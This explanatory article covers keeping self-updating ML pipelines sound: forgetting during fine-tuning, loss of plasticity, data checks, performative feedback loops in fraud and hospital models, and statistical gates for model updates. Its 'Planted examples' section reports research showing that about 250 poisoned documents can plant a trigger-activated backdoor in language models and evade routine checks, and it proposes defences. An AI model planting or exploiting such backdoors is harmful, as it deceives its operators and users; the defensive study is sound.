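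More recent evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning has a worse reputation than it deserves. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated earlier experiments with smaller weight adjustments and fewer examples in each training batch. On a tool-use task, models trained this way scored 1.03 percentage points lower than those trained with the best settings for the new task, a difference of about one question on the 97-question test. They kept 9.27 points more on a set of old abilities. In another experiment, supervised fine-tuning with different settings matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss of old abilities.

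Joshi and colleagues conclude that developers should choose settings based on both gain on the new task and retention of old abilities. One of their rules is to maximize the gain while allowing old abilities to fall by no more than a fixed amount, $\epsilon$. A self-updating pipeline could apply this rule automatically once a person had chosen the old abilities and the acceptable loss. The researchers' own list of abilities has nine categories, including coding, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests. But they measured the average across the list, so a large fall in one category could still satisfy the rule if the others stayed steady.

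Their results don't fully overturn those of *RL's Razor*, which also compared many settings for each method. Both studies could be right if gentler supervised training works by keeping the model's answers closer to its original ones.

Self-distillation is meant to provide the benefits of reinforcement learning without a scoring system. A model that has been shown an example answer teaches a copy of itself that hasn't. The copy makes its own attempts and learns from the teacher's feedback on them. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) reported that a model trained this way learned several skills in sequence without losing earlier ones, and that the method clearly outperformed supervised fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues found that well-tuned supervised training was competitive with self-distillation, although self-distillation was less sensitive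 to the choice of settings.

Results for a related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), conflict more directly. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that SDPO gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than GRPO, an established form of reinforcement learning, when training a model on a set of coding problems. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that SDPO caused more forgetting than GRPO in continual post-training and sometimes collapsed. They attribute this partly to a loop in which the teacher and student reinforce each other's errors. The second result is a greater concern for pipelines that update the same model many times, since such errors can build up from one update to the next.

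Other methods reduce forgetting by restricting which examples the model learns from or which weights can change. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to words in the training answers that contradict a confident prediction by the model. These words produce large changes to the weights, and excluding them from training almost eliminated forgetting. Excluding them could be dangerous when the world has changed. The model would need to learn from the first labelled frauds from the gift card gang, but these would contradict its confident predictions and could be excluded.

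Sparse memory finetuning trains only a small part of the network. It uses memory layers, which contain many slots, only a few of which are used for each input. Training changes only the slots most relevant to the new material. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) found that this gave a better trade-off between learning facts and forgetting than either full fine-tuning or LoRA, a widely used type of adapter. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to existing pretrained models, which then adapted quickly with minimal forgetting. With full fine-tuning, the models learned little and did much worse on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. For facts that change often, it may be simpler to have the model look them up in an external database, as the 2025 paper acknowledges.

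Replay also remains useful for language models. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the latest model answer a small number of old prompts, then mix the high-scoring answers into the next round of training. They describe ordinary replay as a strong baseline. Replaying low-scoring answers was consistently worse than ordinary replay, so the method depends on a reliable way to score answers to the old prompts.

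### When a network stops learning

A network that has trained for a long time can also get worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Backward transfer does not detect this. If each task's score is lower than the last but does not change afterwards, backward transfer is zero. When tasks are equally difficult, a sign of lost plasticity is a decline in $a_{i,i}$, the model's score on each task right after training on it.

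In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated the problem using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to distinguish two randomly chosen types of object. For each task, they trained it with 250 passes through 1,200 images, then tested it on 200 others. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the same as that of a simple linear model.

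To find out why, the researchers examined networks that learned 800 versions of a digit-recognition task. With one setting, up to a quarter of the units (the network's basic computing elements) had died, meaning they output zero for every image tested and could hardly learn any more. The weights had also grown larger on average, and more units had become redundant. Some standard training tools made matters worse, including Adam, a very common method of adjusting weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Penalizing large weights helped, especially when combined with small random changes, but only within a narrow range of settings.

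Their own remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a few of the least useful units to fresh random values. In a layer of 2,000 units, a typical setting replaces one unit every five examples. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't affect the model's predictions at first, and the algorithm doesn't reset it again until it has had time to learn. With this method, the network did better on the 5,000th ImageNet task than on the first.

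These experiments measured the ability to learn new tasks, not the retention of old ones. A unit that contributes little to this month's predictions might be essential for detecting a type of fraud seen last year, so resetting it could increase forgetting. A pipeline using the method would still have to test old abilities separately.

Larger models appear to lose plasticity later. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each time. At regular intervals they trained a temporary copy on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly it learned. At first, experience with other languages made learning Vietnamese easier in most of the models. Eventually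 the trend reversed in all of them, with the point of reversal roughly following

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.83}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token training periods. Doubling the size of the model delays the reversal by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that it would come after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The larger figure is a long extrapolation, since that model would be 22 times the size of any in the experiment.

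The measured effects were small, and reversal means that learning has begun to slow, not that it has stopped. But the problem also appeared in three small models trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages, so it can occur without sudden changes of task.

A model that the bank retrains from scratch every week avoids loss of plasticity, because each version starts with fresh weights. A pipeline that keeps training the same weights could monitor the problem as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did, by periodically training a temporary copy on a fixed task and recording how quickly it learns. If learning slows, the team can start again with fresh weights, provided it still has enough data to train them.

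## Guarding the data the system learns from

The methods described so far assume that the new training data are sound. But a software bug can corrupt them, the current model's own decisions can distort them, and outsiders can plant false examples in them. Any of these can make a retrained model worse than the one it replaces, and the new model may still pass a test on data from the same source.

### Checking for broken data

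At Meta, where pipelines retrain models every few hours or days, engineers often need longer than that to find and fix a bug. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, explain that models can therefore train on corrupted records before anyone repairs the source. Each new model must do well on a holdout before release, but the holdout comes from the same recent data and probably contains the same corruption. For example, a fraud model trained on amounts mistakenly recorded in cents would do well on a holdout with the same error.

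A pipeline can check the data before it retrains. A schema check compares every record with a list of expected columns, types and limits, so it would reject a payment with a negative amount. A completeness check measures the share of records that have a value in each column, so it would detect when a broken app stopped sending the device type. A distribution check compares the values in each column with those from earlier days.

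If nobody had set an upper limit on amounts, only the distribution check would catch the switch from euros to cents. Suppose the average payment is €50 and the company that makes the mistake relays 5% of the bank's payments. The average recorded amount would then jump to almost €300.

Distribution checks have to allow for normal variation. A common rule takes a daily statistic $Q$, such as a column's average, and raises an alert when

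$$\left|Q(t) - \bar{Q}_7\right| > z\,\sigma_7$$

where $\bar{Q}_7$ and $\sigma_7$ are the mean and standard deviation of $Q$ over the previous seven days, and $z$ is a threshold, often 3. This works for a few columns, but some of Meta's data sets have tens of thousands. Seven days give only a rough estimate of normal variation, so even if the statistics are normally distributed and $z$ is 3, a sound column would trigger the rule about 3% of the time. With 20,000 columns, that means roughly 600 alerts on a day when nothing was wrong. Some columns really are broken on almost any day, but most of these faults don't affect the model's accuracy.

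Meta's engineers first tried an alert for any column whose completeness fell by more than 30%. It produced so many false alarms that they silenced it. Some spent months adjusting the thresholds, and eventually they abandoned the method.

Shankar and colleagues replaced it with a system called GATE. Every day, GATE computes six statistics for each column, including its completeness, its mean and how far its distribution has moved since the day before. It expresses each statistic as a number of standard deviations from the recent average, then averages the results within groups of correlated columns. A harmless fault in one column hardly changes its group's average, while a serious fault upstream tends to shift the whole group. GATE then compares the day with the most similar earlier days and raises an alert if even those are very different. A quiet Saturday can therefore match earlier Saturdays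 even when it is far from the weekly average.

The researchers tested GATE on two Instagram data sets, each with more than 20,000 columns and about a month of data. The models predicted whether users would click on recommended posts. A day counted as a failure if the click rate, the model's loss or the accuracy of its probabilities got worse by more than a set amount. The researchers set each method's threshold to catch 90% of failures, then measured its precision, the share of alerts that were correct.

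GATE's precision was on average 2.9 times that of an earlier method on one data set and 1.3 times on the other. Since precision can't exceed 100%, about two-thirds or more of the earlier method's alerts on the first data set must have been false for at least one of the three levels of severity tested. On the second data set, 44% to 59% of days were failures, so a method that raised an alert every day would have been right about half the time.

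This is a small test. The first data set had only about five to ten failures, depending on the severity level, and catching 90% of five means catching all five. One unusual day could change the result considerably.

Instagram can find out within a day whether an alert was justified, but a bank's fraud team would wait a month for labels. The team would also have to keep a record of each alert until that day's payments reached the training data. If a fault lasts longer than a week, the seven-day average consists entirely of faulty days and the alerts stop. They start again when an engineer fixes the feed, because correct amounts now look abnormal. The pipeline should therefore exclude the suspect days from training until somebody clears them.

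The pipeline can safely block an update automatically after a schema failure, since the current model stays in service. A distribution alert is harder to act on because a real change, such as the arrival of the foreign bank's customers, can look like a fault. If the pipeline blocks every unusual batch, the model will go out of date when it most needs retraining.

A person can often tell the difference by looking at which columns changed. In one case at Meta, engineers had spent several days trying to find out why a model's performance had fallen, without success. Most of the model's 10,000 or more columns had at least one abnormal statistic. The group GATE ranked as most abnormal included many audio-related columns, which led the engineers to a bug affecting sound.

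### When a model changes its own training data

Correct records can also mislead a model that helped produce them. If a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down the quickest road, that road becomes slow. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it is supposed to predict. Perdomo and colleagues began the mathematical study of the problem with *Performative Prediction* (2020).

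Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights $\theta$. Each retraining then fits the next model to data produced under the last one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an example $z$. The process settles if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, or how far their distribution can move per unit of change in the weights. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a high value means the loss rises steeply on either side of the best weights. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the final weights by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the distance shrinks if this ratio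 is below 1.

Suppose a bank charges borrowers more interest when its model rates them as risky, and the extra cost pushes some of them into default. In one group, 4% would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate. If the model predicts 4%, then 6% default. The retrained model predicts 6%, and 7% default. The next predicts 7%, and 7.5% default. For squared error $\gamma/\beta$ is 1, and the sensitivity is 0.5, so the gap between predicted and actual default rates halves with each retraining, and the predictions settle at 8%. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points instead, the predictions would keep climbing.

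At 8% the model is correct, but the bank has doubled the default rate. A model that always predicted zero would keep defaults at 4% and have a lower average squared error (0.040 compared with 0.074). *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a more extreme case, in which retraining settles on the model with the highest possible loss on the data it produces. When the data respond only weakly to the model, retraining settles close to the best model.

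Sometimes only part of the data responds to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the condition for predictions to settle is then easier to meet. If a quarter of the loan records came from borrowers whose interest rate did not depend on the model, a sensitivity of 1.2 would in effect fall to 0.9, and the predictions would settle. But outside events, such as a recession, can move the point they are converging on.

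An operator can't treat this theory as a safety guarantee. *Performative Prediction* proves that retraining may never settle if the loss isn't strongly convex, no matter how smooth the loss is or how small the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is, and the losses used to train neural networks generally aren't strongly convex. The operator would also need to know $\varepsilon$, which usually means deploying different models and observing how people respond.

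### Payments that never receive a label

In fraud detection, the previous model's decisions leave gaps in the training data, because blocked payments get no reliable labels. According to the abstract of a talk from the payments company Stripe, published by PyData, training only on payments with known outcomes would leave too little fraud in the data, and new models would "forget" how to detect it.

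Suppose that 1,250 of a bank's payments each day fit an obvious pattern, such as buying several expensive phones for delivery to a new address, and that 1,000 of them are fraudulent. A model that has learned the pattern goes into service on day 0 and blocks all 1,250 every day, so the bank never finds out which 250 were genuine.

The team keeps retraining on the latest 90 days of labelled payments. On day 120 that window covers days 1 to 90 and contains no examples of the pattern, so the new model cannot learn it. If the model approves these payments, the bank lets through 30,000 frauds of €100 each before the first labels arrive on day 150, costing €3 million.

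Replaying old frauds would prevent this forgetting, but the examples would become outdated. After a year of blocking every such payment, the bank would not know whether the pattern still indicated fraud. Labelling every blocked payment as fraud would be no better, because the 250 genuine payments would enter the training data as frauds. If the thieves moved on to another trick, the bank would keep blocking honest customers and recording each block as a success.

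### Evidence from hospitals

Medical models can create the same kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model estimates that a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient goes without it and dies. After more such deaths, the retrained model puts the chance for similar patients at zero. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses when a model can cause harm while still appearing to separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. It also finds that a drop in how well the model appears to separate them can be a sign that it has helped.

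A useful model can instead make its own future training data misleading. When one of its warnings leads doctors to prevent a death, the hospital's records show a patient with dangerous symptoms who survived. A model trained on many such records will underestimate the danger of those symptoms.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this effect with intensive-care records. They divided the records into ten successive periods and trained a model to predict deaths. In each period they changed the outcome for some of the patients the model had correctly flagged, as if doctors had saved them, then retrained it. After each update they set the model's threshold so that it flagged 90% of the patients who died.

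In one simulation, only 5% of correct warnings saved a life, yet after one retraining the model's specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) fell from 44% to 27%. The share of survivors receiving a false alarm therefore rose from 56% to 73%. Performance roughly levelled off after one or two retrainings, leaving the model worse than it was originally.

The final version of the study, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, appeared in 2023 and used 130,000 admissions from hospitals in New York and Boston. A model for predicting deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining. A death-prediction model built after a hospital had started using a kidney-injury model also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because preventing kidney injuries also prevents some deaths. When both models were in use, acting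 on one model's prediction could change the patient's condition and make the other's prediction out of date, which reduced effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

Prevented deaths may not explain all of the fall in specificity. The 2022 simulation also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients with low scores, and that 1% of those the model had correctly left unflagged would die as a result. For example, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients would die without the model. If it flags 900 of them and doctors save 45, the old threshold still catches 89.5% of the remaining deaths and barely needs to change. But neglect adds about 40 deaths among patients with low scores. The old threshold then catches only 86% of deaths, and the model has to flag many more survivors to get back to 90%. However, Vaid and colleagues say that retraining damaged the model even with little or no neglect.

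Successful treatment can also distort the measured performance of a model that hasn't changed. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points. Its measured sensitivity (the share of bad outcomes it flagged) was wrong by about 40%, and its precision by about 65%, although its real performance was constant. In a pipeline with an accuracy trigger, this apparent decline would start retraining on the altered outcomes, which could replace a good model with a worse one.

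Ansari and colleagues correct the precision by estimating what would have happened without the model:

$$\text{corrected precision} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE}{P(A)}$$

Here $A$ is an alert, $D$ is the bad outcome and $CE$ is the model's effect on the overall rate of that outcome, which is negative if the model helps. Suppose the model raises an alert for 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the 100 would deteriorate, but doctors prevent this in 20 cases, so the observed precision is 20%. Since $CE$ is −0.02 and $P(A)$ is 0.1, the correction restores it to 40%.

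The correction worked well in simulations, but it requires an accurate estimate of how much the treatment helps. It also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both who receives treatment and how they fare, which nobody can verify from the data.

Some models can avoid much of this trouble because they rarely need retraining. Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to estimate nearly every resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Family doctors can see the scores and act on them, so the records used to build version 4, from 2013 to 2018, include any effects of version 3. But Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) found in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* that a model trained once on earlier data showed no significant decline at later dates up to May 2017. The health service recalculates the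 scores monthly from new records, but it left the version 3 model unchanged from 2013 to 2023.

### Exempting a random group

The most direct remedy is to keep a small random group outside the model's influence and learn from that group's outcomes. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes how adding randomness to a live system lets engineers evaluate the current model correctly and collect unbiased training data for new ones.

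The fraud team could approve a random 1% of the payments that its model would otherwise block. For the pattern involving expensive phones, that means about 12 or 13 payments a day, including ten frauds that cost €1,000 in total. Over 90 days the bank would collect about 1,125 labelled examples and lose €90,000, compared with the €3 million it would lose if the model forgot the pattern. Each example would count 100 times in training, because it stands for 100 blocked payments. The bank should exempt randomly chosen cards rather than individual payments, because otherwise a thief who kept trying would eventually get through.

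*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes that a hospital give no risk score to one group of patients and train the next model on their records. If the group is too small, the new model will be inaccurate, but a larger group denies more patients the benefit of the current model. The hospital can't substitute patients who had a score but received no treatment, because doctors did not choose at random whom to treat.

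Ansari and colleagues object that withholding predictions becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on them as part of standard care. A hospital could instead compare whole wards with and without the model, but Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

Keeping a log of interventions is less intrusive. The log records each prediction, whether anyone acted on it and what they did, so the team knows which outcomes the model may have changed. Vaid and colleagues tried giving the new model data on which patients had been affected, and tried removing those patients from its training data. Neither method fully restored the model's performance. Models tended to rely too heavily on the extra data, and removing patients left fewer examples of the outcome being predicted.

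*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains why a log alone may not be enough. Dropping the treated patients leaves a biased sample, because doctors don't choose whom to treat at random. Statisticians often compensate by giving extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. But if everyone above a certain score receives treatment, there are no similar untreated patients to weight. The fraud model has the same problem because it blocks every payment above its threshold, so the bank needs the random exemptions as well as the log.

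A bank can log its decisions easily because its own software blocks the payments. A hospital has to find out whether a doctor acted because of the alert, and Vaid and colleagues warn that it might have to stop using the model until it built a system to record this. Once the records exist, software can choose the exempt group and apply the weights automatically. People should decide how large the group is, because they are deciding how much harm to accept in return for better data.

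### Planted examples

Anyone who can add examples to the training data can try to change what the model learns. Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, was an early public warning. Users soon got it to post offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that the company's head of research apologised two days after the launch for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Some of the posts only repeated what users had told the bot to say, so the episode is weak evidence about how much bad data it takes to alter a trained model.

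In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In their main experiment, the trigger made a language model produce gibberish. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text.

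In models of every size tested, 250 poisoned documents created the backdoor, but 100 did not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger data sets safer. Souly and colleagues found that training on more than 20 times as much clean text gave no extra protection.

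In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved normally and did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned ones.

The study covered only simple behaviours and models much smaller than today's largest, and it did not test whether backdoors planted in early training would survive the later training that makes a model safe and helpful. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one type of backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data. The figure of 250 also can't be applied to a small fraud classifier, which learns from very different data.

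Even so, the results expose a weakness in the checks described earlier. A few hundred documents among millions would hardly affect the daily statistics that GATE monitors. A holdout of ordinary prompts would not reveal the backdoor either, because it would not contain the trigger. A filter that lets through a fixed percentage of bad data becomes weaker as the data set grows, because at 0.01% it would allow 100 bad documents in a million but 1,000 in ten million.

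Souly and colleagues suggest filtering the data before training, searching the trained model for hidden behaviours, and training it further on clean data. A self-updating pipeline can also record the source of every example and limit how many it accepts from any one source. The limit should apply across all updates, because one that resets each week would let small contributions accumulate. Products that learn from users' ratings need similar limits.

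These controls can run automatically, but none can prove that a model has not been poisoned. The operator should keep a checkpoint from before the model learned from any untrusted data, along with the records needed to retrain it without a suspect source. Returning to last week's version might not help, because planted examples could have entered the training data months earlier.

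## Testing a candidate before it replaces the incumbent

An update gate is a test that a candidate must pass before it replaces the incumbent. A gate that installs whichever model scores higher will sometimes install the worse one by luck, even if the training data are sound. A statistical test can limit this risk for one update. Limiting it over hundreds of updates takes stronger evidence, but a gate that requires too much evidence can block every improvement.

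### Comparing two models on the same cases

Suppose again that the incumbent catches 150 of the 200 frauds in a test and the candidate catches 153. The candidate might catch everything the incumbent catches plus three more, in which case the models disagree on three frauds, always in the candidate's favour. Or it might catch 23 frauds that the incumbent misses and miss 20 that the incumbent catches, in which case they disagree on 43 and the split is nearly even.

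Only the disagreements carry information about which model is better. Wherever the models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the case adds nothing to the difference between them. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. The probability that the candidate wins at least $n_+$ of $M$ disagreements by luck is then

$$p = P\left(\text{Binomial}\left(M, \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \ge n_+\right)$$

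This probability is 12.5% for three wins out of three and about 38% for 23 out of 43, so neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. Five wins out of five would be significant, at 3.1%. The calculation is an exact form of McNemar's test, a 1947 method that *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains as a way to compare two classifiers.

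Testing both models on the same cases also removes the chance that one gets easier cases than the other. If the team tested two equally good models on separate sets of 200 frauds, the difference between their totals would have a standard deviation of about 8.7 frauds. On a shared set, it would be 6.6 with 43 disagreements and 3.2 with ten. Comparing models that mostly agree therefore takes less test data. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), 500 test cases were too few to detect the expected improvement reliably, while 2,000 gave a nearly 80% chance of detecting it. But 500 would have been enough if the two models had agreed on 97.5% of the cases.

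The same idea can save labels. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, starts from the inequality

$$|\Delta| \le B\rho$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the models' average losses, $\rho$ is the share of cases on which they disagree, and $B$ is the largest possible loss on one case. The pipeline can measure $\rho$ without any labels by running both models on live traffic. If $B\rho$ is clearly below the loss the operator will tolerate, the candidate passes at once. Otherwise the pipeline asks people to label a random sample of the disagreements and ignores the rest of the traffic.

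Balachandran tested this method on 715 pairs of classifiers and 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models. With a tolerance of one percentage point of accuracy, 56% of the main tests on acceptable updates needed no labels. When the models disagreed more often, the median test needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when traffic was labelled at random. The method raised an alarm on 98.6% of the updates that lowered accuracy by two points or more, and on none of the harmless ones. The number of disagreements alone would have been a poor guide to harm, because many harmful updates changed only 1% or 2% of the answers.

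A fraud team could not use plain accuracy in this test. Suppose the incumbent blocks 2,500 payments a day, 1,500 of them fraudulent. A candidate that approved every payment would let those 1,500 frauds through, but it would disagree with the incumbent on only 0.25% of payments, so with a tolerance of one percentage point it would pass without any labels. A candidate that learned to flag small gift card purchases would catch the gang's 100 frauds a day but also flag 100 genuine purchases, leaving plain accuracy unchanged. The team should weight each error by its cost, or test frauds and genuine payments separately.

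The choice of which cases to label must also not depend on the correct label. Balachandran warns that sending a case for review because a user has complained would invalidate the guarantee, and many fraud labels arrive this way. A worse gap arises when the incumbent blocks a payment that the candidate would have approved, because the test needs the payment's outcome and the bank never learns it. The random exemptions that provide unbiased training data would also provide these outcomes.

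### How errors build up over many updates

Suppose the pipeline tests one candidate a week, every candidate is worse than the incumbent, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes within a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$$

The damage can last, because the worse model becomes the incumbent and the next candidate only has to beat that.

The usual remedy is an error budget. The team chooses a total risk $\delta$ for the whole life of the pipeline and allows test number $t$ an error probability of

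$$\alpha_t = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 t^2}$$

The sum $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots$ equals $\pi^2/6$, so these allowances never add up to more than $\delta$, however long the pipeline runs. The probability of ever making an error can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, even if the tests are related. With $\delta = 5\%$, the first test has an allowance of 3.0%, the second 0.76%, and the 52nd about 0.0011%, or one in 89,000.

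A candidate that wins every disagreement needs six wins to pass the first test and 17 to pass the 52nd. The evidence required less than triples, even though the allowance shrinks by a factor of 2,700. A team that knew it would run exactly 52 tests could divide the budget equally and require 11 wins each time. Rejected candidates also use up the budget, so a pipeline that tests daily reaches the strict levels seven times sooner than one that tests weekly.

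Checking a single test repeatedly and stopping as soon as the candidate is ahead also inflates the error rate, because ordinary tests assume that the number of cases was fixed in advance. Balachandran's method is "anytime-valid", meaning that its error limit holds even if the pipeline checks the result after every case and stops at any point.

*PACE* (2026) applies an anytime-valid test to software agents that modify themselves. In one set of experiments, when an agent kept every change that scored higher, 33% to 53% of the changes it kept were not real improvements. With the test, the agent kept no false improvements and still kept the one real improvement at every setting tried. An alternative that spread the error rate over the tests on a fixed schedule missed this improvement entirely at its strictest setting. The development sets had only 20 to 80 cases, which gave little evidence to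 meet a strict threshold.

### Reusing a holdout

An error budget of this kind assumes that the test data did not influence the candidate's design. This is true if each test uses new cases, but labelled data are often scarce, so teams test one candidate after another on the same holdout. If the results influence the next candidate, the pipeline gradually fits its models to that holdout.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much a reused holdout set can overstate a model's accuracy. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin toss, so no model could do better than 50% on new data. They imitated an analyst who keeps features that correlate with the label in both sets and combines the best 500. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on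 the holdout set.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, places software between the analyst and the holdout. For each model, it compares the score on the training data with the score on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and subtracts one from a budget. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops returning scores. In the coin-toss experiment, it prevented the overfitting. But the researchers had set the threshold at four percentage points, so the scores could be off by up to that much, which is too coarse for judging a routine retraining that gains half a point.

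Even a plain "pass" or "fail" reveals something about the holdout. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe a system that tests every new version of a model and calculates how many labels this requires. After $H$ tests there are $2^H$ possible sequences of passes and failures, each of which might have led to a different next model. The system makes the holdout large enough for the guarantee to cover all of them:

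$$n = \frac{H \ln 2 - \ln \delta}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A team that reuses one holdout needs 6,279 labelled cases to run 32 tests of whether a model's accuracy is above some minimum, with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of five percentage points and a total error probability $\delta$ of 0.01%. A new holdout for every test would require about 81,000 cases in all. But with a tolerance of one point, even the reused holdout needs 156,955 cases.

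After the planned number of tests, ease.ml/ci alerts the developers that they need a new holdout set. They can then use the old one as development data. The system also reduces the number of labels needed by concentrating on examples where the old and new models disagree. If a new model changes at most 10% of the old one's predictions, comparing the two to within one percentage point takes 2,188 labels for a single test.

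*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on automatic pipeline search. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification pipeline in each of 200 rounds, such as a different algorithm, feature subset or hyperparameter. Every gate reused one holdout of 2,000 to 10,000 cases. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by competing gates did not really improve the pipeline. The new method, REUSE, accepted no such changes, and its final pipelines were within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

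REUSE reports to the search only which candidate passed, if any. It compares each candidate with the incumbent by counting wins on the cases where they disagree, as in the fraud example, and divides its allowed risk of error among all the decision histories that could have led to that comparison. The number of histories grows quickly, so later improvements have to be larger for the gate to detect them. Suppose a pipeline tests one candidate a week on the same 10,000 cases, allows an overall 5% risk of error, and the models disagree on 5% of cases. By the researchers' formula, the smallest improvement it can reliably detect rises from about 0.7 percentage points in the first week to 1.7 in the 52nd, if it has accepted five updates by then.

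The fraud team can avoid most of this problem because it gets labels for another 7 million payments, including 14,000 frauds, every week. It can test on each new week's payments first and then add them to the training data. If a search has used that week to choose among hundreds of pipelines, the chosen pipeline still needs to be tested on other payments. A hospital with only a few hundred new labelled cases a year would have to limit how often it uses its holdout.

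### Approval policies for medical software

A gate can also let a model deteriorate without making any statistical errors. Many gates accept a candidate that is slightly worse than the incumbent, since requiring a clear improvement would rule out useful changes such as a model that costs less to run. If the tolerance is one percentage point, ten successive candidates could each be 0.9 points worse than the model they replace. All ten would be correctly accepted, and together they would lower performance by nine points. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. Balachandran's error budget limits the number of false verdicts but does not stop tolerated losses from adding up.

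In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several ways of approving updates to a diagnostic model. They measured the model's quality by its sensitivity (sick patients identified) and specificity (healthy patients cleared). A candidate was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered neither by more than five points.

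The simplest policies tested each candidate against a single model. "Reset" used the last approved model, and "Baseline" used the first. A stricter policy, BAC (for "bad approval count"), required a candidate to pass a test against every model approved so far and limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time periods. Another version, BABR, regained some of its error budget whenever it found a clearly better model.

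In one simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated from one candidate to the next. In another, the candidates improved for 15 periods and then alternated between 10 periods of decline and 10 of improvement. The table shows the average sensitivity of the last approved model.

| Policy | Slowly worsening candidates | Rising and falling candidates |
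|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

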